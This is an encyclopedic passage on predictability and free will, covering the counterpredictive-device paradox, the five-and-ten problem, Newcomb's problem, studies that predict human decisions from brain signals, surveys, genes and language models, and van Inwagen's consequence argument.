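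Victor Gijsbers argued in 2023 that the paradox can arise even if the predictor is outside the world and doesn't reveal its prediction. In Takács's account of the argument, even an external predictor must follow some procedure to derive a prediction from the initial state and the laws. If the world can contain a machine that follows the same procedure, that machine can work out the prediction and do the opposite. Gijsbers holds that this has the same structure as Turing's proof about the halting problem. Rummens replied in 2024 that such a formal construction has no bearing on physical agents. Syrakos objects that the halting problem concerns what a program will do over unlimited time, whereas the paradox concerns an event at a known time, so one can predict it by following the steps up to that time. Gijsbers's machine would also need a complete description of a world that includes the machine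 itself, and would have to finish calculating before it acted. His argument does not apply to an external predictor whose calculation nothing in the world can reproduce.

Ismael argues that no embedded predictor could have the data it needs. Even in a Newtonian world, it would have to know that it had left nothing out, which no amount of observation can establish. Relativity adds a second problem, because light that SIP9000 could not have detected by 11:59 could still reach the box by noon, as in the example of Mary's star. Ismael compares the paradox to that of a time traveller who tries to kill his grandfather. If SIP9000 had information that settled which bulb would light, it could pass this information to a machine designed to prevent that outcome. On her view, the structure of space and time prevents such information from being available early enough.

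SIP9000 does not seem to fail because of ignorance, though Ismael's argument explains why it could not know everything. A well-shielded box would respond to the buttons in the same way whatever was approaching from space. Dorst adds in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability* that a predictor could guess the missing facts. In his example, a scientist called Avi guesses the laws of nature and the complete state of the universe at some past time. Her colleague Trey uses the guess to calculate which light a counterpredictive device will turn on, and feeds the result into the device. The device turns on the other light, so Avi's guess must have been wrong. Any other guess would also have been wrong, even though the past state had already occurred.

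Dorst thinks this is mysterious unless we adopt the Humean view of laws, on which laws are summaries of everything that ever happens rather than rules that exist beforehand and make things happen. Avi's guess leads to an event that the laws must also summarise, so the guess helps to make itself false. Dorst compares her to someone who has to name a melody by playing a note that changes the melody. Ismael proposed this solution in a 2016 book before she turned to the argument about data.

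Dorst accepts that this explanation works only if the future does not yet exist, an idea that is hard to reconcile with relativity. There is also a simpler explanation. In a deterministic world, Avi's guess follows from the state she is trying to guess. Different past states would have led her to different guesses, but no state that leads to a working device and a correct calculation by Trey could also lead her to guess that state correctly. Her guess and the device's behaviour have common causes, so nothing in the future needs to interfere with her. Dorst concedes that the impossibility may need no explanation, but he prefers to have one if it is available.

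Takács traces the paradox to self-prediction. She argues that once a prediction affects an agent, the agent and the predictor form a single system, and the predictor has to predict itself. She imagines that Peter has a computer that reads his brain and displays what he will decide. Reading the display changes his brain, so she concludes that he will decide something else. But a change in his brain need not change his decision. If Peter reads that he will order paella, and he wants paella, he can still order it. Takács also concludes that "scientific determinism" contradicts itself, but she defines it to include predictability from within the world, which premises 1 to 3 of the argument about responsibility do not assume.

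Syrakos denies that there is a paradox. Asking SIP9000 to predict the colour by pressing a button is the same as asking it to light the bulb that matches the button it presses, which the wiring makes impossible. The task only looks possible because the instruction uses the word "predict". This fits the mathematics, since an equation without a solution is not evidence against determinism.

The paradox adds less to the question of freedom. In *The Paradox of Predictability*, Ismael (2016) suggests that our actions are free in a practical sense because we can do the opposite of what anyone tells us we will do. But the box with two bulbs can do that too, and nobody would hold it responsible for anything. People can also choose which predictions to defy, an ability that Rummens and Cuypers call "take-it-or-leave-it control". A father who is told that he will miss his daughter's concert may make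 sure he gets there, but if he is told that he will keep a promise, he has no reason to break it. This ability to respond to reasons is a better candidate for what responsibility requires, though it too may be deterministic.

### Predicting a choice while making it

A person deciding what to do might try to predict her own decision. The philosopher Isaac Levi held that "deliberation crowds out prediction", meaning that someone choosing between options cannot coherently assign probabilities to which one she will choose. Wolfgang Spohn had already proposed in 1977 that decision theory should exclude such probabilities.

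One of Levi and Spohn's arguments concerns bets, which decision theorists often use to measure how strongly people believe something. Suppose Nora is choosing between tea and coffee and thinks there is a 30% chance that she will order tea. She should then consider 30 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if she does. But she decides whether the ticket pays. If she cares much more about the drink than about the dollar, the ticket is worth a dollar to her if she prefers tea and nothing if she prefers coffee. Her price depends on which drink she prefers, so we can't use it to measure how likely she thinks each choice is. Levi and Spohn also argued that such probabilities are useless for choosing, because Nora needs to know which drink would be better, not which one she will probably order.

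Critics, including Włodek Rabinowicz, James Joyce and Alan Hájek, reply that people can have probabilities for their own choices while deliberating. The betting argument may only show that bets are a bad way to measure these probabilities. A hot thermometer changes the temperature of a small glass of water, but the water still had a temperature beforehand. Lloyd, who ordered the same lunch for years, could have noticed his own record while reading the menu and still made a choice. The critics have the stronger argument about probabilities. Certainty is harder to defend, because if Nora is already sure that she will order coffee, it is unclear what she has left to decide.

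Ismael takes a position between the two. She treats a decision as a self-fulfilling prediction, like a machine's answer to the question "What answer are you about to display?" Any answer the machine displays will be true, so it can display any of them. In the same way, evidence about what Nora will decide does not limit what she can decide, but once she has decided, she can use her decision to predict what she will drink. This is the rule *f*(*p*) = *p* again, with Nora's preferences selecting the fixed point. Ismael also thinks that Lloyd misidentified the source of the feeling of freedom. Even if Nora could predict her decision very quickly, she could use the prediction as a reason to decide otherwise.

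### The five-and-ten problem

For some artificial agents, proving things about their own actions can lead to a bad choice. The standard example comes from agent foundations, a field that studies idealised reasoning agents mathematically. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant discuss it in *Embedded Agency*. A program called A can take either a $5 note or a $10 note, and it gets the value of the note it takes. It knows its own code and the rules of its world. To choose, it searches for a proof of a statement of this form:

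"If A takes the $5, it gets *x* dollars, and if A takes the $10, it gets *y* dollars."

If A finds a proof in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. This rule can fail even though the $10 note is obviously worth more. The problem involves the following statement, *S*: "If A takes the $5, it gets $5, and if A takes the $10, it gets $0." In standard logic, "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false. A can therefore reason as follows.

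1. Suppose that *S* has a proof that A can find.
2. A will find it and take the $5, because 5 is greater than 0.
3. The first half of *S* is then true because A gets $5, and the second half is true because A does not take the $10.
4. So if *S* has a proof, *S* is true.

Martin Löb's theorem, published in 1955, shows that if a formal system of the usual kind can prove "if *S* has a proof, then *S* is true", it can also prove *S*. So *S* does have a proof, and if A searches for long enough, it will find that proof and take the $5. A has not proved anything false, but the statement about the $10 is true only because A leaves the $10 alone, and A leaves it alone because it has proved the statement.

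One remedy is called playing chicken with the universe. A first searches for a proof that it will *not* take a particular note, and if it finds one, it takes that note at once. Suppose that *S* still had a proof. Since A knows that the $10 note is worth $10, it could extend that proof by a few lines to show that it will not take the $10. If the first search covers slightly longer proofs than the second, A would find the extended proof and take the $10, and the system would have proved something false. A sound system cannot prove anything false, so *S* has no proof that A could find, and A takes the $10.

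The remedy makes A a counterpredictive device with respect to its own proofs, so A cannot prove in advance which note it will leave. This is a limited version of what Levi and Spohn wanted. But the problem arises from logical certainty and from the way A interprets "if". Nora can believe that she will probably order coffee without having to conclude that tea would be worthless.

### Newcomb's problem

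An agent may also know that someone has predicted its choice without knowing what the prediction was. The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known case in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) describes a version in which a transparent box contains $1,000 and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. A person may take only the opaque box or both boxes. A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that the person would take only that box, and has left the box empty otherwise. The predictor has made thousands of such predictions and has never been wrong.

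One argument favours taking both boxes. The money is already in place, and whatever the opaque box contains, taking both gives the person $1,000 more. This is *causal* reasoning, which asks what the choice can bring about. *Evidential* reasoning asks what the choice indicates, and it favours taking one box, because people who do so nearly always find the million. If the predictor is right with probability *r*, the expected payoffs are:

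- one box: *r* × $1,000,000
- both boxes: $1,000 + (1 − *r*) × $1,000,000

Taking one box has the higher expected payoff if *r* is above 0.5005, so the predictor needs to be only slightly better than a coin toss. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) gives this value as the point where the two kinds of reasoning start to conflict. Newcomb himself would have taken one box. Benford recalls in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (2010) that Newcomb asked why anyone would fight a God-like being.

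### An experiment with a pretended predictor

In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) tested how people behave in a small version of the problem, using four online studies with 1,305 participants in total. In the main task, Box A always contained $1 and Box B contained either $3 or nothing. Participants read that an AI system had predicted their choice, that Box B contained $3 only if the system had predicted they would take Box B alone, and that nothing they did could now change the contents. They were not told how accurate the system was. No AI actually predicted anything. In Study 1, for example, the software always "predicted" that the participant would take one box.

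In Study 1, 41% of the 100 participants who believed that an AI had predicted their choice took only Box B, compared with 26% of the 100 for whom a random wheel had determined the contents. Study 2, with 601 participants, also tested whether interacting with the system first made a difference. Some participants exchanged eight messages with a chatbot that asked about their purchases and attitude to risk, then claimed to know what they would do. Study 3 gave 303 people three imaginary decisions, such as whether to attend another job interview when the company had already made its decision by predicting whether they would attend.

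| Study and condition | Took one box with AI prediction | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 41% | 26% with a random wheel |
| Study 2, no interaction | 45.0% | 15.3% with a random generator |
| Study 2, interaction first | 42.0% | 15.3% with a random generator |
| Study 3, imaginary situations | 26.7% | 10.6% with no prediction, 36.6% with a human expert's prediction |

Naito and Shirado combined Studies 1 and 2 and calculated that AI prediction multiplied the odds of taking one box by 3.39 (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70). Odds are the number who take one box divided by the number who take both, so this does not mean that people were 3.39 times as likely to take one box. The odds ratio differed greatly between the studies, at about 2 in Study 1 and between 4 and 4.5 in Study 2. Everyone who took one box gave up a guaranteed dollar, which reduced average earnings by 10.7% if Box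 B was full and by 42.9% if it was empty, compared with taking both boxes.

Naito and Shirado propose that belief in the predictor moves people from causal to evidential reasoning. Many participants who took one box did explain their choice by referring to the prediction. But with these payoffs, evidential reasoning favours one box only if the predictor is right more than two thirds of the time, and participants in the AI conditions of Study 2 estimated its accuracy at about 62% on average. At that accuracy, one box is worth $1.86 on average and both are worth $2.14. Participants who took one box did not rate the system as significantly more accurate than those who took both did. Naito and Shirado therefore add a second factor, how closely people expect their final choice to match the one they anticipate making. Their statistical model gave an 82.6% probability that AI prediction strengthened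 this factor, which they accept is not decisive. Beliefs about free will and determinism had no detectable connection with what people chose.

In Study 4, 201 people played five rounds and learned the prediction and the result after each one. For about half of them, the system always predicted one box, and for the others it always predicted both. In the first group, the share who took one box stayed about the same. In the second, where Box B was always empty, that share fell to 30.6% by the last round. This was still twice the 15.3% in the random conditions of Study 2, although participants in that study chose only once.

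The system's overall accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% over the five rounds, even though its predictions never changed. Naito and Shirado describe this as a self-fulfilling prophecy. Simple learning could explain much of it, since people who keep finding Box B empty have good reason to start taking the dollar in Box A. Either way, someone who saw only the accuracy figures might think the system was getting better at predicting people.

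## How well human decisions can be predicted from earlier states

The pretend AI in Naito and Shirado's last study reached 59.2% accuracy without predicting anything. Some studies that do predict human choices report similar accuracy. How meaningful such a score is depends on how accurate a forecaster could be with no information about the person.

### Reading the scores

If a person presses a left and a right button equally often, guessing gives 50%. A forecaster would score 60% by knowing the answer one time in five and tossing a coin the other four times. Information theory measures the gain in *bits*, where one bit is the amount that settles an even two-way choice. A forecaster who is right with probability *p*, whichever button it is, supplies this many bits per choice:

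1 + *p* log<sub>2</sub> *p* + (1 − *p*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*)

When two options are equally likely, a prediction that is 60% accurate for each gives about 0.03 bits of information about the choice, leaving 97% of the uncertainty. At 80% accuracy it gives 0.28 bits, and even at 90% it gives only 0.53.

With rare outcomes, the percentage of right answers can mislead badly. If 6% of families suffer an eviction, someone who forecasts "no eviction" for everybody is right 94% of the time and has not identified a single family at risk. Researchers therefore often use a different score, *R*<sup>2</sup>, which also works for quantities such as school grades:

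*R*<sup>2</sup> = 1 − (squared errors of the forecasts) / (squared errors from guessing the average for everyone)

An *R*<sup>2</sup> of 0 means the forecasts are no better than always guessing the average, and 1 means they are perfect. Because *R*<sup>2</sup> is based on squared errors, a value of 0.2 means the typical error is only about a tenth smaller than it would be from guessing the average.

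### Seconds before the act

The best-known experiments test whether brain activity reveals a decision before the person is aware of making it. In *Time of Conscious Intention to Act* (1983), Libet, Gleason and colleagues asked students to flex their fingers or wrist whenever they felt like it, while a spot of light circled a dial every 2.56 seconds. The students reported where the spot had been when they first felt the urge to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the *readiness potential*, a slow build-up of negative voltage that precedes voluntary movements. In the five students with usable data, this build-up began on average about 350 milliseconds before the reported urge when all movements were spontaneous, and about 800 milliseconds before when the students had planned some of them.

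Libet and colleagues concluded that the brain can begin a voluntary act unconsciously, but they did not predict any acts, so the experiment has no hit rate. A computer averaged 40 recordings at a time, lined up by the moment when the muscle became active. Because every recording ended in a movement, the averages could not show how often a similar build-up of brain activity occurs without one. *The performance of mind* adds that the students had consciously decided to move before any build-up began, so at most their awareness of the exact moment came late.

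*Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (Soon, Brass and colleagues, 2008) reported an actual prediction of people's choices. Subjects lay in a brain scanner, watched letters that changed every half second, and pressed a left or right button when they felt the urge. They then picked out the letter that had been on the screen when they decided. A program learned to tell left from right presses by the pattern of activity in each part of the brain. Patterns in the frontopolar cortex, at the very front of the brain, carried information about the choice seven seconds before the subjects were aware of deciding. The scanner measures blood flow, which lags behind nerve cell activity, so the real lead may have been as long as ten seconds.

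The predictions come impressively early, but their accuracy is low. *Timing and awareness of movement decisions* reports an accuracy of 55 to 60%, compared with 50% for guessing, so each prediction carried only 0.007 to 0.03 bits of information. A slight leaning towards one button would be enough to produce this accuracy, even if no decision had yet been made. People who try to choose freely also fall into patterns, which might make their choices predictable without a scanner, though Soon and colleagues report checks that ruled out carry-over from the previous trial. Bode, He and colleagues (2011) later repeated the experiment with sharper images of the frontopolar cortex in *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI*.

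Recordings from inside the brain predict decisions more accurately, but less far ahead. Fried, Mukamel and Kreiman (2011), in *Internally Generated Preactivation of Single Neurons in Human Medial Frontal Cortex*, studied twelve people with epilepsy whose doctors had implanted electrodes to find the source of their seizures. The patients did a version of Libet's task while the electrodes recorded 1,019 units, each a single neuron or a small cluster. Using 256 units from the supplementary motor area, a region involved in preparing movements, a program predicted the decision with more than 80% accuracy 700 milliseconds before the patients reported deciding.

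That figure measures how well the program could distinguish activity shortly before a decision from activity one or two seconds earlier. It cannot be compared directly with the 60% from the scanner, which measures how well the choice of button could be predicted. Fried and colleagues also pooled the units from different patients as if they belonged to one brain. In a session with a single patient, 37 units recorded together gave 73% accuracy half a second before the decision. Another program, which estimated when the decision occurred, detected it in 98% of trials and placed it on average 152 milliseconds too early, with a standard deviation of 370 milliseconds. Three further patients could choose which hand to use, and the activity of their neurons predicted the choice well above chance.

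### The build-up as drifting noise

The readiness potential looks like the trace of a brain preparing to act. Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, proposed that it is mostly a product of averaging. In their model, the activity *x* that leads to a movement changes in each short interval Δ*t* by

(*I* − *kx*) Δ*t* + noise.

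Here *I* is a weak, steady input that comes from having agreed to move at some point, and *k* is a leak that pulls high activity back down. Together they keep *x* a little below a threshold, and the person moves when a random fluctuation carries *x* over it.

The grievance counter illustrates why this produces a build-up. Suppose coin tosses replace the insults and kindnesses. Heads raises the counter by one, tails lowers it by one unless it is already at 0, and the agent strikes when it reaches 3. If many records are lined up at the moment of the blow, the counter is always at 2 one toss earlier and at 1 two tosses earlier. Three tosses earlier, it is at 0 in three quarters of the records and at 2 in the rest, an average of 0.5. The average therefore climbs from 0.5 to 1, 2 and 3, steepening like the readiness potential, although nothing was preparing the blow and the next toss could always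 have come up tails.

Schurger and colleagues set the model's parameters to match how long people waited before moving. With the same parameters, the model reproduced the average shape of the early readiness potential in 14 people almost exactly (*r*<sup>2</sup> = 0.96). They also tested a new prediction of the model by interrupting people at random with a click that meant "move now". If activity is always drifting, it should sometimes be near the threshold when the click comes, and the response should then be fast. The fastest third of responses did follow a more negative voltage in the half second before the click, even though participants could not predict when the click would come.

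On this account, the brain commits to moving only about 150 milliseconds before the movement, close to when people report the urge to move. The earlier activity affects how likely a movement is at a given moment, but it is not an unconscious decision to move.

The dispute was still open in 2025, when Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz acknowledged in *Probing for intentions* a criticism that other models fit the same data, including one in which activity rises in a straight line at a speed that varies between trials. In their experiment, 24 students pressed a key whenever they liked. If they heard a tone, they had to hold still and then say whether they had been preparing to move. In the 20 students with a visible readiness potential, the build-up before the tone was no larger when they answered yes than when they answered no. It appeared before the tone only in trials where the student moved anyway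 because it was too late to stop. Adding those trials to the "yes" group produced an apparent link with awareness, which may explain why an earlier study had found one. Gavenas and colleagues think that people can notice the drifting activity when asked about it, but that its onset is not the onset of an intention.

Griffin, Schurger and Garagnani (2025), in *Spontaneous emergence of slow ramping prior to decision states*, also support the late-decision account, using a simulated network of brain areas, and describe the debate as ongoing. Work published in 2026 has narrowed the debate but not settled it. *Tracing the neural trajectories of evidence accumulation and motor preparation processes* compared free and forced choices in 49 adults, looking for the brain signals that accompany judgements about what people see. Finding these signals in free choices would suggest that the choices and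 judgements share a mechanism, but not that noise drives it. Schurger (2026), in *No evidence for modulation of the readiness potential by respiratory phase*, showed that a reported link between breathing and the readiness potential was another pattern created by the way researchers line up their recordings, because both are related to the moment of movement.

Both sides study acts that do not matter to anyone. Scientific American's *Neuroscientists Should Set a High Bar for Evidence against Free Will*, a 2025 opinion piece by several researchers in the field, points out that responsibility usually concerns meaningful decisions, often with longer horizons. There is some evidence that brain activity before a decision depends on whether the decision matters. In a 2019 experiment described in Scientific American's *Free Will Is Only an Illusion if You Are, Too*, Uri Maoz, Liad Mudrik and their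 colleagues asked people to choose between two charities. A readiness potential preceded the choice when both charities would get $500 regardless, but not when the choice determined which charity got $1,000. The readiness potential may therefore be useless for predicting the decisions for which people praise and blame each other.

### From childhood to adolescence

Predictions over years start from surveys instead of brain signals. The largest test is the Fragile Families Challenge, which used a study of several thousand American children and their families. Researchers used data from birth to age nine to try to predict six outcomes at age fifteen: the child's school grades and perseverance, the family's material hardship, and whether the family was evicted, a carer lost a job or a carer took job training. The organisers withheld some of the outcomes so that nobody could fit a model to them.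 According to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, 160 teams took part, some building on social theory and others starting from as many variables as possible.

In the results Matthew Salganik and his colleagues published in 2020, the best entries reached an *R*<sup>2</sup> of about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. They used data with nearly 13,000 variables but did only slightly better than a simple model with four. The scores for different outcomes are hard to compare, because 21% of carers in the training data had lost a job and 23% had taken training, but only 6% of families had been evicted.

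Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 families from the study at length to find out why the forecasts were so poor (*The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*). Such a forecast can go wrong because the survey may have left out something important, such as a helpful neighbour, or because the sample may contain too few similar families to learn from. Something may also happen after the data end, which a description of a nine-year-old could include only if it covered the surroundings as widely as in the example of Mary's star. An eviction depends on the landlord's decisions as much as the tenant's, so these outcomes only loosely measure how predictable anyone's own choices are.

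Richer data can improve predictions. *Large language models predict cognition and education*, a 2025 study of Britons born in 1958, used language models to predict cognitive ability and education from essays the participants had written as children. The predictions were about as accurate as those based on genetic data or expert assessment, or more accurate. This also held among the 1,618 people with complete records, although the results varied more.

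### From conception

A *polygenic score* uses only a person's DNA, which apart from rare mutations stays as it was at fertilisation. At each of many places in the genome, a person has zero, one or two copies of a particular variant. The score multiplies each count by a weight and adds up the results:

score = *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>*n*</sub>*x*<sub>*n*</sub>

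The weights come from large studies of how strongly each genetic variant is associated with the trait. For years of schooling, Aysu Okbay and colleagues derived them in 2022 using data from about three million people. Their score accounted for 12 to 16% of the variation in schooling in new samples of people with European ancestry, which reduces the typical prediction error by 6 to 8%.

Part of this small success does not come from the effect of a person's own genes. Parents provide a home as well as DNA, and children with high scores tend to have parents with high scores and more education. Comparing siblings removes the influence of these family differences, because siblings have the same parents and chance determines which half of each parent's DNA each sibling gets. When Okbay and colleagues adjusted for the parents' scores, which serves the same purpose, the association with schooling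 fell to roughly half its size. The share of variation explained depends on the square of the association, so it fell to about a quarter of its size, or 3 to 4%.

Better weights might raise these figures, but no score of this kind could predict how identical twins will differ, because both twins get the same score. Premise 3 also requires information about everything that will reach the person later, and no data set comes close to containing that.

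### Models of persons

A different approach is to train one model on the choices of many people. Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues published in 2025, is the language model Llama 3.1, trained further on psychological experiments written out as text. *Not Even Wrong* (Pirolli, 2025) reports that the data include more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 tasks. Given a description of a task and what a participant has done so far, Centaur gives probabilities for the participant's next choice.

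Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than the specialised models that psychologists had built for single tasks. Binz and colleagues report an average score of 0.44 for Centaur and 0.56 for the specialised models. The score is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the choice the person actually made, so lower is better. These averages correspond to typical probabilities of about 64% (*e*<sup>−0.44</sup>) for Centaur and 57% (*e*<sup>−0.56</sup>) for the specialised models. The improvement is real, but considerable uncertainty remains about what an individual participant will choose.

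Most criticism of Centaur has concerned what it explains. Pirolli argues that it leads towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) likewise questions whether matching people's behaviour shows that a model shares the mechanisms behind it. Neither objection makes the predictions less accurate. If the critics are right, though, Centaur resembles the computer in the safe, which could predict the cook's breakfast without anything like his thoughts. The resemblance is weak, because Krumm and Müller's conjecture is about reproducing decisions exactly, and a cruder method may well be enough to predict most of them correctly.

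*Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) extends the approach to how programmers understand code. It also describes how Binz and colleagues used Centaur as a benchmark, repeatedly refining a simple, readable model of a task until it predicted almost as well as Centaur did, which partly answers the critics.

Other researchers simulate particular people. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues gave a language model the transcripts of two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans and had it answer survey questions as each of them would. The simulations matched about 69% of a person's answers. When the people themselves were asked again two weeks later, they matched about 81% of their own. The headline accuracy of 85% is the first figure divided by the second. The 81% is a sensible benchmark but not a limit on prediction, since someone who knew what had happened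 to a person in those two weeks might have foreseen some of the changed answers.

### One person's act and the average of many

A forecaster can closely predict a group's total without knowing what each member will do, as with the thousand agents who each heard one insult. A housing office can plan its budget around a 6% eviction rate even if it cannot tell which families will be evicted. Individual acts can also be easy to predict if they are habitual, like Lloyd's lunch order, or if nearly everyone does the same thing, like stopping at a red light. Researchers avoid such cases because there is little to discover in them. Soon and colleagues chose a task in which people had no reason to prefer either button, so their 60% accuracy is not an estimate of how predictable people are in general.

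Determinism is a claim about the *complete* state of the world, whereas the predictors described here used only a few dozen neurons, a questionnaire, a strand of DNA or a transcript. Suppose a forecaster predicts which button someone will press and is right 60% of the time. The choice may be fully determined by thousands of details, of which the forecaster has measured a few, or there may be a real 60% chance of pressing left that no further measurement would change. Both cases would produce the same record of hits and misses, so the low score is not evidence for either. Even 99% accuracy would not show whether the choice was determined, since the remaining 1% could still be chance.

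## Whether an agent whose decision is fixed could have done otherwise

Clara sees a cyclist fall off his bike. She wonders whether to help, decides that she is in too much of a hurry, and walks on. People who blame her probably assume that she could have helped. But if determinism is true, the state of the world before she was born and the laws of nature together determined that she would walk on, whether or not anyone could have predicted it.

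This gives incompatibilists a way to defend premise 4, which says that people are not responsible for an outcome if it is wholly fixed by things they are not responsible for. They can argue that if such things fix what Clara does, she is unable to do anything else, and that nobody is responsible for what they were unable to avoid. Some compatibilists reply that Clara was able to help even if determinism is true. Others reply that she can be responsible even if she was unable to help.

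### The consequence argument

Van Inwagen's *consequence argument* is the best-known argument that determinism would take away the ability to do otherwise. He introduced it in *The Incompatibility of Free Will and Determinism* (van Inwagen, 1975), nine years after Carl Ginet published a similar argument. If determinism is true, everything people do is a consequence of the laws of nature and the remote past. Nobody has any say over the laws or what happened before they were born, so nobody has any say over what follows from them, including their own actions.

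The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003) sets out a formal version from van Inwagen's 1983 book. "N *p*" means that *p* is true and that nobody, now or in the past, has had a choice about it. "□*p*" means that *p* is logically necessary, and "*p* → *q*" means that *q* is true if *p* is. The argument uses two rules:

- Alpha: from □*p*, infer N *p*.
- Beta: from N *p* and N (*p* → *q*), infer N *q*.

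Alpha reflects the fact that nobody has a choice about logical truths. Van Inwagen illustrated Beta with an exploding sun. If nobody has a choice about whether the sun explodes, or about whether all life on Earth ends if it does, then nobody has a choice about whether all life on Earth ends.

Let *H* describe the complete state of the world at some time before any agents existed, let *L* state all the laws of nature, and let *P* be "Clara walks on".

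1. □((*H* & *L*) → *P*). This follows from determinism.
2. □(*H* → (*L* → *P*)). This is line 1 rearranged.
3. N (*H* → (*L* → *P*)). This follows from line 2 by Alpha.
4. N *H*. This is the premise that nobody has a choice about the remote past.
5. N (*L* → *P*). This follows from lines 3 and 4 by Beta.
6. N *L*. This is the premise that nobody has a choice about the laws.
7. N *P*. This follows from lines 5 and 6 by Beta.

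So Clara had no choice about walking on. Since *P* could be any true statement, the argument would show that nobody in a deterministic world ever has a choice about anything.

The argument resembles a well-known fallacy but is not an instance of it. It is necessary that if "it will rain tomorrow" is true, it will rain tomorrow. It does not follow that the rain is necessary, even if the statement is true. Van Inwagen assumes that nobody has a choice about *H* and *L*, as well as that they are true, and he needs Beta to conclude that nobody has a choice about *P*.

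### The coin that nobody tossed

In 1996 Thomas McKay and David Johnson argued that Beta is invalid. Alpha and Beta together imply agglomeration, the principle that if nobody has a choice about *p* and nobody has a choice about *q*, then nobody has a choice about whether both are true. Hausmann (2025) derives this principle in *How to Make Beta Better*.

1. □(*p* → (*q* → (*p* & *q*))). This is a truth of logic.
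2. N (*p* → (*q* → (*p* & *q*))). This follows by Alpha.
3. N (*q* → (*p* & *q*)). This follows from line 2 and N *p* by Beta.
4. N (*p* & *q*). This follows from line 3 and N *q* by Beta.

Suppose nobody tosses a fair coin, although someone could have. Let *p* be "the coin does not land heads" and *q* be "the coin does not land tails". Both are true. Nobody had a choice about *p*, because nobody can make a fair coin land heads, and nobody had a choice about *q*, because nobody can make it land tails. But someone did have a choice about whether *p* and *q* are both true, since a toss would have made one of them false. Agglomeration therefore fails, and because Alpha is hard to deny, most philosophers reject Beta.

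The example depends on how we treat tosses that never happened. *Revisiting McKay and Johnson's counterexample to (β)* (2022) shows that Beta is valid on Robert Stalnaker's theory of such cases. On that theory, either the coin would have landed heads or it would have landed tails. If it would have landed heads, someone could have made *p* false by tossing it, and so had a choice about *p* after all.

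Van Inwagen accepted the counterexample and redefined his operator. He now calls a truth *untouchable* if no human being has ever been able to act in such a way that it might have been false. The coin is no longer a counterexample, because someone could have tossed it and it might then have landed heads or tails. So neither "the coin does not land heads" nor "the coin does not land tails" is untouchable.

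Hausmann proves that Beta is valid with this new meaning, given standard principles about what would or might have happened. The proof is simplest for a related rule that David Widerker proposed. If "U *p*" means that *p* is an untouchable truth, Widerker's rule lets us infer U *q* from U *p* and □(*p* → *q*). In other words, if *p* would still have been true whatever anyone had done, and *p* guarantees *q*, then *q* would still have been true whatever anyone had done. With this rule, the consequence argument needs only three lines.

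1. U (*H* & *L*). This is the premise that the past and the laws are untouchable.
2. □((*H* & *L*) → *P*). This follows from determinism.
3. U *P*. This follows by Widerker's rule.

The repair secures the logic but makes the premise less obvious. Everyone agrees that Clara had no choice about the Big Bang, but it is less clear that she was unable to do anything that would have required a different past or different laws. If determinism is true, helping the cyclist would have required one or the other, so a compatibilist who thinks she was able to help has to reject line 1.

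### Breaking a law

David Lewis explained in 1981 how a compatibilist can reject it without giving Clara superhuman powers. He distinguished two abilities:

- the ability to do something such that, if she did it, a law would have been broken
- the ability to break a law, by an act that would itself violate the law or cause its violation.

According to Lewis, Clara needs only the weaker ability in order to help the cyclist, whereas she would need the ability to break a law in order to run faster than light. When we ask what would have happened if she had helped, we imagine a past exactly like the real one until shortly before her decision. Then something small happens that the actual laws do not allow, perhaps a few extra neurons firing, and as a result she decides to help. Her decision comes after this "miracle" and so does not cause it, and helping the cyclist does not itself break a law.

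Other philosophers prefer to hold the laws fixed when they imagine such cases. On their view, the past would have been at least slightly different all the way back to the Big Bang, but Clara would not have caused that difference either. As the Stanford Encyclopedia puts it, using our abilities always depends partly on circumstances outside our control.

Under Lewis's distinction, the part of the formal argument that a compatibilist rejects depends on what "choice" means. Šuster notes in *Arguing about Free Will* that in the weak sense the laws are avoidable, so N *L* is false. In the strong sense, nobody has a choice about the past or the laws, but Clara still has a choice about whether she walks on, so a compatibilist has to reject Beta.

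Van Inwagen finds even the weaker ability incredible. In *Ginet's Principle* (van Inwagen, 2025), he defends Ginet's idea that our freedom is "the freedom to add to the given past". Suppose that at five o'clock the past and the laws already determine that Tim will drink a third martini at 7:07. If Tim is able to stop at two, he is able to do something he will do only if something causally impossible happens first. Van Inwagen calls this an ability to work miracles. He points out that an ability can be miraculous even if the result breaks no law. No law prevents a person from being in Jerusalem thirty seconds from now, but someone on another continent would need a miracle to get there in that time.

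Van Inwagen adds a puzzle about promising. Suppose a time traveller has convinced you that next week you will answer yes to an important question, and a friend begs you to promise to say no. If you believe in determinism, you think you will say no only if something causally impossible happens, so you can't honestly promise. Yet if you are also a compatibilist, you may believe that you are able to say no. Van Inwagen is not sure how a compatibilist should explain refusing to promise. But the difficulty seems to come from your belief about what you will say and not to depend on determinism, since a libertarian who trusted the same time traveller could not sincerely promise to say no either, even if she thought she was able to.

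Van Inwagen also suggests a defence for compatibilists. The past and the laws may ensure that a window never breaks, because nothing will ever hit it, but it would still break if a brick hit it. Tim could likewise have an ability that he will certainly never use. Van Inwagen concedes that he has only identified compatibilism's unwelcome consequences and has not refuted it.

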